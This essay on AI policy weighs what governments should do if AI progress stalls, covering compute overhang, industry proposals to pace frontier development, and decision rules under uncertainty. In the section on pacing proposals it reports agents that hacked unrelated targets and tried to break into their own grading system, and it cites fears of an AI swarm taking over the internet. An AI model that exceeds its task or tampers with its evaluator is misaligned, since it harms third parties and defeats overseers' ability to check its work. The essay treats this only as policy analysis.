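Leicht's point about credibility has weakened since 2024, because some forecasts Leicht thought a plateau might discredit, such as AI agents arriving within a few years, have come true. If progress stopped now, people who had warned about AI would lose credibility mainly on superintelligence.

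### How large the jump could be

Suppose AI stalls for five years while computation per dollar keeps growing by 50% a year, the recent rate that Genewein and colleagues give. That growth might not continue in a slump, but if it did, a developer could buy 7.6 times as much computation for the same money after five years.

Effective compute, which also reflects better algorithms and higher spending, has recently grown about 11-fold a year. The table shows how many months of growth at that pace would equal the overhang, for three rates of price decline.

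| Yearly fall in the price of computation | Computation for the same money after five years | Months of recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 times as much | 3 |
| One third | 7.6 times as much | 10 |
| Half | 32 times as much | 17 |

A five-year stall would therefore store up much less progress than it prevented. The danger is that this progress could be released quickly, because a developer could make up ten months of growth in a single training run, leaving regulators no intermediate models to learn from. Cheaper computation alone, with costs falling by a third each year, would take more than eleven years to build up Leicht's factor of 100.

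Better algorithms would add to the jump. If researchers made them 1.5 times more efficient each year, half the recent rate, the combined increase after five years would be 58-fold, equal to about 20 months of recent growth. Investors excited by a new method might also spend more. Raising the budget for the largest run from $500 million to $5 billion would multiply the computation by a further factor of ten.

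### Whether the hardware would be there, and would fit

Leicht expects computing to keep getting cheaper because many industries pay for it. The same thing happened in earlier AI winters. Buyers of personal computers and video games financed faster chips through the 1990s, and in 2012 researchers trained the neural network that revived the field on two graphics cards made for gamers.

AI companies are now much more important customers, particularly for memory chips. If their orders disappeared, hardware prices would probably drop sharply at first, as chipmakers cleared their stock and failed companies sold their equipment. After that, prices might fall more slowly than before the stall, because chipmakers would have less money to develop the next generation. Much of the hardware that large cloud companies bought in 2026 would also be near retirement after a five-year stall, because they generally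 expect a server to last about five or six years.

The overhang would depend on what caused the stall. A war that destroyed chip factories would leave almost no overhang. A technical limit would leave a large one if customers kept paying for existing AI, because companies would continue buying chips to serve them.

OpenAI's pretraining is a small example of progress arriving late and fast. A long plateau ended in what thezvi calls a "huge leap". The company presumably made some of the investment behind that leap during the plateau. But its funding never collapsed, so the example supports Leicht's argument only for stalls in which companies keep spending.

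A new method could use old chips only if it needed the kind of arithmetic they do well. Graphics cards suited neural networks by luck, because drawing a scene and training a network both involve many simple calculations at once. Chips designed for today's models are more specialised, so it might take years to develop suitable hardware for a very different method.

In the Government Office for Science's outlook to 2040, Slow Burn is the scenario in which progress slows and misuse is mostly under control. The Office suggests that developers in this scenario might find designs that rely less on scale. Extra training compute would then help them less, but they could use their stored-up chips to run a great many copies as soon as the design worked. This overhang of chips would let the new AI spread suddenly, even if it did not make the AI much more capable.

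The adoption overhang is more certain, because it doesn't depend on chip prices. A business that rents AI from a supplier can often switch to a new model by changing a setting, and the new model gets every permission the old one had. An agent that could already move a company's money would keep that power after an upgrade to a far more capable model. Governments could reduce this danger during the stall by requiring companies in sensitive fields to review an agent's permissions whenever they change the model behind it.

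### Whether regulators would use the time

The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could leave institutions more likely to be "surprised" by sudden breakthroughs. It says organisations might instead use the extra time to prepare, and does not predict which would happen. In Slow Burn, investors' cutbacks limit safety research, so regulators would have less new knowledge to draw on. The office also says a slowdown would make China more likely to overtake the United States, in which case a breakthrough might come from a company that Western regulators had never supervised.

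Public health offers some evidence that governments make good use of a lull that follows a painful experience. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then created an emergency route for approving diagnostic tests, and used it to approve its first Covid-19 test in early February 2020. Many countries that had escaped MERS were slower.

AI has not yet caused a comparable shock. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal had minor direct effects, and most of the public has never experienced a serious AI accident. If AI progress stalled now, countries without an agency to keep studying it would probably become complacent. An agency would also need to choose carefully what to learn, because its technical standards for language models might be useless after a breakthrough, but its ability to test unfamiliar systems and companies' habit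 of reporting incidents to it would still help.

### The proposals to pace the frontier

Repealing every limit on AI development would restart progress if the limits were causing the stall, but would do little during an AI winter. The possibility of a stall caused by policy became a mainstream subject in September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies called for a slower pace.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could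 take over the entire internet.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that current models are good subjects for this research, and that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

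His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, as some banks do for their supervisors.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists the international agreements Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the next easiest would require tests before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder to agree on, and a substantial limit on the overall pace would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

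This would be a slowdown at most. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast", and he does not want to halt training.

TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea within hours, but Altman and Musk meant different things by it. Altman accepted that progress should be slower than it could be and thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expected research to continue at much the same speed and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would protect the public from misuse for a while, but companies could still use their unreleased models to build stronger ones.

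President Trump dismissed the concerns as "things that won't happen". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone, with a waiver from competition law. AP also quotes Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thinks the necessary cooperation between countries is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Others questioned the motive, including the analyst Carolina Milanesi, who told TheWrap that investors in Anthropic's coming stock market debut would be paying for its credibility on safety.

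### What has come of the proposals

The accord that six company heads signed with Trump on September 29 adopted the idea of outside checks but not the speed limit. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent board members, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open the possibility that governments might later make these measures law. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

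Some companies say they have slowed down. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI reported that in September it had stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to work on safety and security, and that this had a "real competitive cost". Mynavi News reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January and will postpone it again if its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

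Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it to improve future models. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei considers even the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders have little way to check. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the sceptical blogger Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

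The companies also disagree about whether perplexity is a good measure of the pace. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki, who proposed it, expects new abilities to emerge once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed the search for shared measures, but he doubts that a limit on pretraining would be enough. On November 30, Altman proposed a different limit, on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could relax as it grew more confident in safety measures.

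In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and impose his waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. The law would also let authorities block the training or use of models whose safeguards did not match their abilities. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

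### Hanson's objection to holding progress down

In a September 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that strict AI regulation could stay limited to the few companies its supporters want to regulate. He estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years, with a range of 3- to 30-fold. As costs fall, more companies and countries can afford AI of a given power. A government trying to control such AI would have to watch more of them every year, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, Hanson fears that the regulator would end up supervising most computing.

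His figure describes the cost of using AI, whereas a halt mainly restricts training, but the cost of training would fall too. The table starts with a training run that costs $500 million when a halt begins, and uses the growth rates above to estimate what an equally effective run would cost later.

| Years into the halt | Only chips improve (1.5 times a year) | Algorithms also improve 1.5 times a year | Algorithms improve 3 times a year, as recently |
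|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $66 million | $9 million | $270,000 |
| 10 | $9 million | $150,000 | $150 |

The last figure isn't a realistic forecast, because algorithms can't keep improving that fast forever. But even in the middle column, which assumes much slower progress than the recent rate, the number of possible developers grows from a handful of giant companies to thousands of firms and universities within five years.

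Regulators have already had to consider covering more models. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on the higher threshold, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

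Hanson's objection applies much less to a slowdown like the one Amodei proposes. Suppose chips and algorithms together make a given amount of effective compute 4.5 times cheaper each year. If the legal limit also rose 4.5-fold each year, the cost of reaching it would stay the same, and so would the number of companies able to pay. The frontier's effective compute would double about 2.2 times a year instead of the recent 3.5. By this rough arithmetic, governments could slow the frontier's growth by more than a third without having to watch more developers. Hanson himself says the scope of a regime aimed only at the most powerful systems would expand rapidly if the regime held those systems back a great deal.

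He also objects that a global halt would require something close to a world government, whereas countries have mostly given international regulators only the power to reprimand. He adds that people learn to control things mainly by trying to control examples of them, so a ban on powerful AI would also prevent much of the learning that was supposed to make it safe. Amodei's claim that current models are rich subjects for research is a partial answer to this, though it gets weaker the more the next generation differs from this one.

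### How long a halt could last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on frontier AI development, concede that it could not be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or that someone would evade the ban. They don't want a permanent halt anyway, and think it would probably require draconian control over what people think and do.

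They want a halt lasting decades, during which biotechnology would be used to make people more intelligent. They hope the resulting researchers could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt. This gives the halt a purpose and an end, which answers Hanson's complaint that a "pause" could drag on with no solution in sight.

But the plan would take a long time. A person whose genes were edited as an embryo in 2030 would start work as a researcher around 2055. If chips improved 1.5-fold each year over those 25 years, the cost of a $500 million training run would fall to about $20,000, even if nobody found a better algorithm. The halt could last that long only if governments also restricted research on algorithms and limited the chips that people could buy. Methods that made adults more intelligent would shorten the wait, if anyone could develop them.

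Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes the same problem. Its writer, Scott Alexander, thinks that a total stop might still gain a few decades, but that governments would eventually have to ban increasingly ordinary computers or give up. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, pointed to successful bans on human cloning and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both examples are encouraging, although manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals and cloning never promised large profits.

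A halt that some countries ignored would be much shorter. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, in which the leading country stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before its rivals catch up. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the frontier, so such a halt by the US might last less than a year. Amodei therefore combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports to China, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might lengthen the halt, because some rivals would find it harder to advance without a stronger model to copy.

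Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a halt might last too long. Governments have made supposedly temporary bans permanent, as they did with above-ground nuclear tests. He expected that an indefinite pause would either need increasingly harsh enforcement or collapse and release a large compute overhang all at once.

A stall caused by policy is likely to create a larger overhang than one caused by a loss of investment, because chipmakers would keep improving their products and developers would have money ready to spend. Governments could release the overhang gradually by raising the limit in steps. If they halted progress for five years while chips and algorithms each improved by a factor of 1.5 each year, the result would be a 58-fold overhang. If they then let effective compute grow by a factor of 4.5 each year, while chips and algorithms kept improving at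 the same rate, the overhang would halve each year and take almost six years to clear.

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, doubted that governments would be so patient. She expected political pressure to lift the restrictions quickly to grow as countries outside the agreement caught up. A government that wanted a five-year halt and a gradual exit would have to keep its rules in force for about eleven years, and would face the most pressure to abandon them in the second half.

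## How should policy weigh the different trajectories?

A government has to choose its AI rules before it knows whether progress will continue. The sensible choice depends on how likely each trajectory is and how much good or harm a rule would do on it. Even an unlikely trajectory can matter, just as a house is worth insuring against an unlikely fire because the damage would be so great.

### The break-even chance of a stall

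Let b be the net benefit of a rule if AI progress continues, k its net cost if progress stalls, and p the probability of a stall. On average, passing the rule is worth

(1 − p) × b − p × k

If the only alternative is never to pass the rule, a government should pass it whenever this is above zero, which means whenever

p < b / (b + k)

Nobody has measured b or k for an AI rule, so the numbers here are illustrative. With b = 6 and k = 2, the rule would do three times as much good if progress continued as harm if it stalled, and the break-even probability of a stall would be 6/8, or 75%. A legislator who thought a stall twice as likely as continued progress would still have reason to vote for the rule. Raising k to 6 lowers the break-even point to 50%, and raising it to 18 lowers it to 25%. The evidence on compliance costs suggests that k is near the low end of this range for reporting duties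 and near the high end for licences for new models.

A government can also wait and see. If AI stalls, it avoids k entirely. If AI keeps improving, it passes the rule late and keeps only a share r of the benefit, because some lasting harm has already happened. Waiting is worth (1 − p) × r × b, so acting now is better when

p < (1 − r)b / ((1 − r)b + k)

The term (1 − r)b is the benefit lost by delaying. In the earlier example of a strict rule, b = 20, r = 0.4 and the unrecoverable cost k is 10. Acting at once is better there if the chance of a stall is below about 55%, which is why it came out only slightly ahead at even odds.

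The table uses b = 6 and k = 2 again and compares two published figures. The 5% is the appliedAI Institute's estimate of the chance of a three-year plateau. The 28% is the average expert's figure for slow progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. It is not strictly a stall probability, because the experts were forecasting votes for a scenario in which AI still improves.

| Share of benefit kept by waiting (r) | Break-even chance of a stall | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 28% |
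|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | Act now (worth 5.60, against 2.85 for waiting) | Act now (3.76 against 2.16) |
| 0.9 | 23% | Act now (5.60 against 5.13) | Wait (3.89, against 3.76 for acting) |

If waiting would lose half the benefit, acting now is the better choice under either figure, so the disagreement about the odds doesn't affect the decision. If waiting would lose only a tenth, the better choice depends on which figure is right.

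Even then, the choice matters less than the disagreement suggests. At 28%, waiting is better by only 0.13 units, while at 5% acting is better by 0.47. A government that found both figures equally credible could use their average, 16.5%, at which acting is better.

The value of r matters more, and it has to account for the risk that the legislature never passes the rule or passes it too late to do all its good. If a government has a 60% chance of passing a rule in time for it to do 80% as much good as an earlier one, r is only 0.48. California took almost two years to bring its frontier rules into force, while open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models at hacking. An r of 0.9 therefore looks too high for rules on hacking ability. It is more plausible for a rule on recruitment software, where delay does less lasting damage.

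The formula also treats a stall as permanent. Suppose that half of all stalls end while the rule is still in force, and that the rule then brings its usual 6 units. A government that had waited would pass its own rule then and get the share r of those units. With r = 0.5, the break-even chance of a stall rises from 60% to 86%. With r = 0.9, it rises only from 23% to 26%, because a government that can catch up easily gains little from having a rule ready.

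### Rules that also pay in a stall

Some rules do good even if AI never improves. For these, k is negative and there is no break-even probability. Suppose a duty to report incidents brings 2 units if progress continues and 1 unit if it stalls. Its expected value is between 1 and 2 whatever the odds, and waiting can only reduce it, so both someone certain of a stall and someone certain of rapid progress should support the rule.

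Comparing rules across trajectories suggests that incident reporting, many rules on how AI is used, and expert staff are worth having whether or not progress stalls, though this depends on the details. For example, a reporting duty tied to a fixed compute threshold might cover the wrong developers after a few years of stalled progress, and could become less useful or even harmful.

A bill that combines several measures can obscure which ones should pass now and which should wait. Suppose a bill contains the reporting duty above and a strict limit worth 4 units if progress continues and minus 3 if it stalls. Together they have b = 6 and k = 2, the same as the rule in the table. If r = 0.9 and the chance of a stall is 15%, passing the whole bill now beats delaying it. But the strict limit is worth passing now only if the chance of a stall is below about 12%, so the government would do slightly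 better to pass the reporting duty now and delay the limit. Legislators who say they are for or against "AI regulation" are often voting on such a mixture.

### Where present effort counts most

Some people would plan mainly for fast progress even if they thought a stall more likely. If AI stalls, a government that prepared badly has years to notice and correct its mistakes, but if AI improves quickly, that government may not get a second attempt. A trajectory's leverage is the difference that present effort can make on that trajectory.

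Suppose a stall has a 60% chance, but an hour of policy work today achieves three times as much if progress continues as it does if progress stalls. Continued progress then contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units to that hour's expected value and a stall contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so two thirds of the value comes from continued progress even though it is less likely.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives an early formal version of the argument. It compares safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at its arrival in the fifty years after that. Cotton-Barratt argued that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. Extra work therefore adds more to that chance if AI arrives soon, because the total effort will be smaller.

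Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates comparing early and late arrival. By their median answers, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. The product of these is 3.3, so work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as work on late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

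His other calculation instead favored work on late arrival. It assumed that work done today attracts more work later, so effort on each problem grows exponentially. An early boost then carries through to whenever AI arrives, and it no longer matters that the late problem has more years ahead of it. The boost is proportionally larger for whichever problem has received less work so far. The researchers' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This made work on late arrival worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival.

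The estimates behind both results varied widely. The researchers' estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, with a weak case for more attention to early arrival. He left out cases where human-level AI would not arrive within seventy years, because he thought present work would probably matter less in them. His analysis therefore assumed the leverage argument for a very long stall rather than deriving it.

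Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that the organisation calls rough, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2035 case allows for a brief AI winter. Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one is better. It estimates that a future without a takeover is 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to remove 30% to 50% more risk to be as worthwhile as work aimed at 2035.

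A later date is not always better. Forethought ranks the 2045 case below the 2035 case, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments, above all China's, to have gained influence over AI by then. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably matter most if full automation is two to ten years away, while efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power, probably matter most if it is more than ten years away.

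Forethought's advice was for people allocating money or labour, but governments face a similar choice. The ability to test unreleased models is most useful if progress is fast. Training a generation of inspectors or slowly negotiating an agreement with China is useful only if there is time to finish. Some of this slow work has to start early, so a government that planned only for fast progress would reach a long stall without having done it.

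The leverage argument is strongest as advice about where to direct effort, and much weaker as a reason to pass costly rules. It concerns (1 − r)b in the formula above, the benefit that only early action can secure, and leaves out k. A government that drafts an emergency law and never uses it has wasted some officials' time, but if it passes the law, companies and their customers bear the cost every year.

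### How long a mistake would last

A stall would give legislators time to correct a bad rule, but they might not use it. The rules in force when progress stopped could govern the same technology for decades. A badly drawn definition of high-risk software, for example, could hold back useful products in hospitals and banks throughout that time.

Suppose the strict rule costs 0.4 units for each year of a stall. If legislators repeal it after five years, the total cost, k, is 2, as in the table. If it lasts 25 years, k is 10, and the break-even chance of a stall falls from 75% to 37.5% for a government choosing between the rule and no rule. For a government that could wait and keep half the benefit, it falls from 60% to 23%, so that government should wait if the chance of a stall is 28%.

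Laws tend to last. In a sample of close American state referendums held since 1900, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The most likely explanation is that people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over. Policies likely to attract continued interest lasted somewhat less well. By that reasoning, an AI law would be harder to correct in a stall, when attention had moved elsewhere, than while AI was improving and in the news.

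The same figures also count against waiting. Most of the policies that narrowly failed were absent a century later, so a government that misses one chance to legislate may not get another soon. In the formula, long-lasting laws raise k, which favours waiting, while missed chances lower r, which favours acting. The persistence of laws therefore does not by itself settle whether to wait.

A long stall makes a good rule more valuable. Suppose a rule on hiring software did 0.2 units of net good each year. Over a 25-year stall, it would do 5 units of good, nearly as much as the strict rule would do if progress continued. Someone who followed only the leverage argument would neglect the hiring rule because it isn't urgent.

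Governments can act on both arguments by preparing mainly for fast progress while limiting how long any costly rule lasts. If the strict rule expired after five years unless legislators renewed it, k would stay at 2 however long the stall lasted. Governments should word use rules most carefully, because those rules would matter most in a long stall.

### Choosing without probabilities

All these calculations need a value for p, and the OECD and the Government Office for Science both declined to give one. Decision theory has rules for choosing without probabilities, two of which suit this problem.

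One approach is to minimise the largest regret. A policy's regret on a given trajectory is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved. A government works out each policy's regret on every trajectory and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The other is robustness, which means choosing a policy that does acceptably on every trajectory, even if it is not the best on any of them. The government sets a minimum, such as no net harm in a stall, and rejects any policy that falls below it.

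The table uses the same strict rule, with r = 0.5, and adds a mixed policy. Under the mixed policy, the government requires incident reports and hires experts now, but passes the strict rule only if progress continues. All the results are invented.

| Policy | Result in a stall | Result if progress continues | Regret in a stall | Regret if progress continues | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
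| No new rules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Strict rule now | −2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait, then strict rule | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reports and staff now, strict rule later | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed policy has the smallest worst-case regret and is the only one that does good on both trajectories. If progress continues, it does slightly worse than the strict rule because it acts later, but early reports and trained staff preserve most of that rule's benefit.

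The least-regret rule can lead to the wrong choice because it ignores the odds of a stall. Suppose the mixed policy is unavailable and waiting keeps 90% of the benefit. Acting now then has a regret of 2 if progress stalls, while waiting has a regret of only 0.6 if progress continues, so the least-regret choice is to wait. But a government that put the chance of a stall at 5% would do better on average by acting now, as the first table showed.

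The result also depends on which trajectories the government considers. An accelerating trajectory might have results of 0 for no new rules, 12 for the strict rule now, 3 for waiting and 8 for the mixed policy. Adding it raises the mixed policy's largest regret to 4 and leaves the strict rule's at 3, so the strict rule becomes the least-regret choice. A government that required no net harm in a stall would still choose the mixed policy. Because the least-regret method ignores how likely each trajectory is, an advocate of strict rules could get them by adding a sufficiently alarming scenario.

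The ranking also depends on which policies are on the list. In the table, the strict rule and waiting tie, each with a largest regret of 3. Without the mixed policy, the best result in a stall falls from 1 to 0. The strict rule's largest regret then drops to 2 while waiting's stays at 3, so the strict rule ranks ahead. A government's preference between acting and waiting should not depend on whether a third policy is on the list.

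Robustness tests have similar hidden weights. CFG scored its options against five scenarios, only one of which is a plateau. Weighting them equally would in effect put the chance of a plateau at 20%. Testing against the British government's five scenarios, none of which is a stall, would put it at zero. A policy can also pass a robustness test while doing much more good on some trajectories than on others. CFG considers a unified European capital market critical if a few companies dominate AI or if the US and China are in an arms race, but less urgent in a plateau.

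A government usually knows something about the odds, so it can use a range instead of a single number. Suppose its advisers agree only that the chance of a stall is between 5% and 40%. If the break-even point is 60%, the government should act now even if its advisers still disagree, because the whole range falls below that point. If the break-even point is 23%, it falls inside the range, so the range doesn't settle the question. The government can then compare the regret each choice might bring, or look for a mixed policy that makes the choice less stark.

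### What economists and the public support

If people weighed trajectories in this way, their support for costly policies would change with the pace of AI progress they expected. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

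Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, in scenarios much like those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%.

The survey then described six policies. The table shows the share of each group that wanted a policy implemented "with at most minor alterations".

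| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| A government "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy AI electricity use | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
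| Federal job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Karger and colleagues asked about support for the policies only once and did not specify a scenario, so the study cannot show whether support changed with the speed of progress. They asked for two forecasts of each policy's economic effects, one reflecting the respondent's overall expectations and one assuming rapid progress. They also compared respondents who thought rapid progress more likely with those who thought it less likely, but only on their forecasts of growth and labour force participation, not their support for the policies.

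Inferring changes in support from the forecasts would be risky. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise the share of adults in the labour force by 1 percentage point in 2030, and by 2 points if progress was rapid. That was the largest increase they forecast for any of the six policies, yet only 13.7% of them supported it. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or labour force participation, and 62.3% supported it. The economists clearly cared about more than growth and participation, so a larger forecast effect under rapid progress need not mean more support.

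The study is even less informative about a stall, because it did not cover how the policies would perform if progress was slow. Most of the six policies would help people adjust to AI's effects on work, and one would speed AI up. Only the electricity tax resembles a rule for AI companies. It would charge organisations $50 per megawatt-hour on electricity used for AI above 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and give the money to consumers. Economists opposed it by 45.9% to 30.5%, and their median forecast was that it would have no effect on growth or participation. In a stall, the tax would still raise money from data centres running existing models.

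The expert samples are also small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (about 3%) completed the survey, and some of those did not meet the criteria for inclusion. They reweighted the economists by experience and region to correct for some of the resulting bias, but did not reweight the other groups. Even so, sampling is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one over the job guarantee, which 13.7% of economists and 57.1% of the public supported.

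Several economists among the respondents doubted that retraining and similar programmes could keep up if AI advanced rapidly. Many respondents in every group thought rapid progress would make new policies more likely in the long run, and some implied that governments would do little until AI had caused more disruption. If those respondents are right, many governments will wait whether or not waiting is the better choice, and r will depend on how well they have prepared by then.

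Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement about the future economy came more from different views of what a given pace of AI progress would do than from different views of what that pace would be. In the terms of the formula, the economists disagreed more about b than about p. Those who thought rapid progress relatively unlikely expected it to bring growth of 3.5% a year to 2030 if it happened, and those who thought it more likely expected 3.3%. These forecasts cover the economy and not catastrophes, but they suggest that agreement about the odds of a stall would leave much of the argument over policy unresolved.
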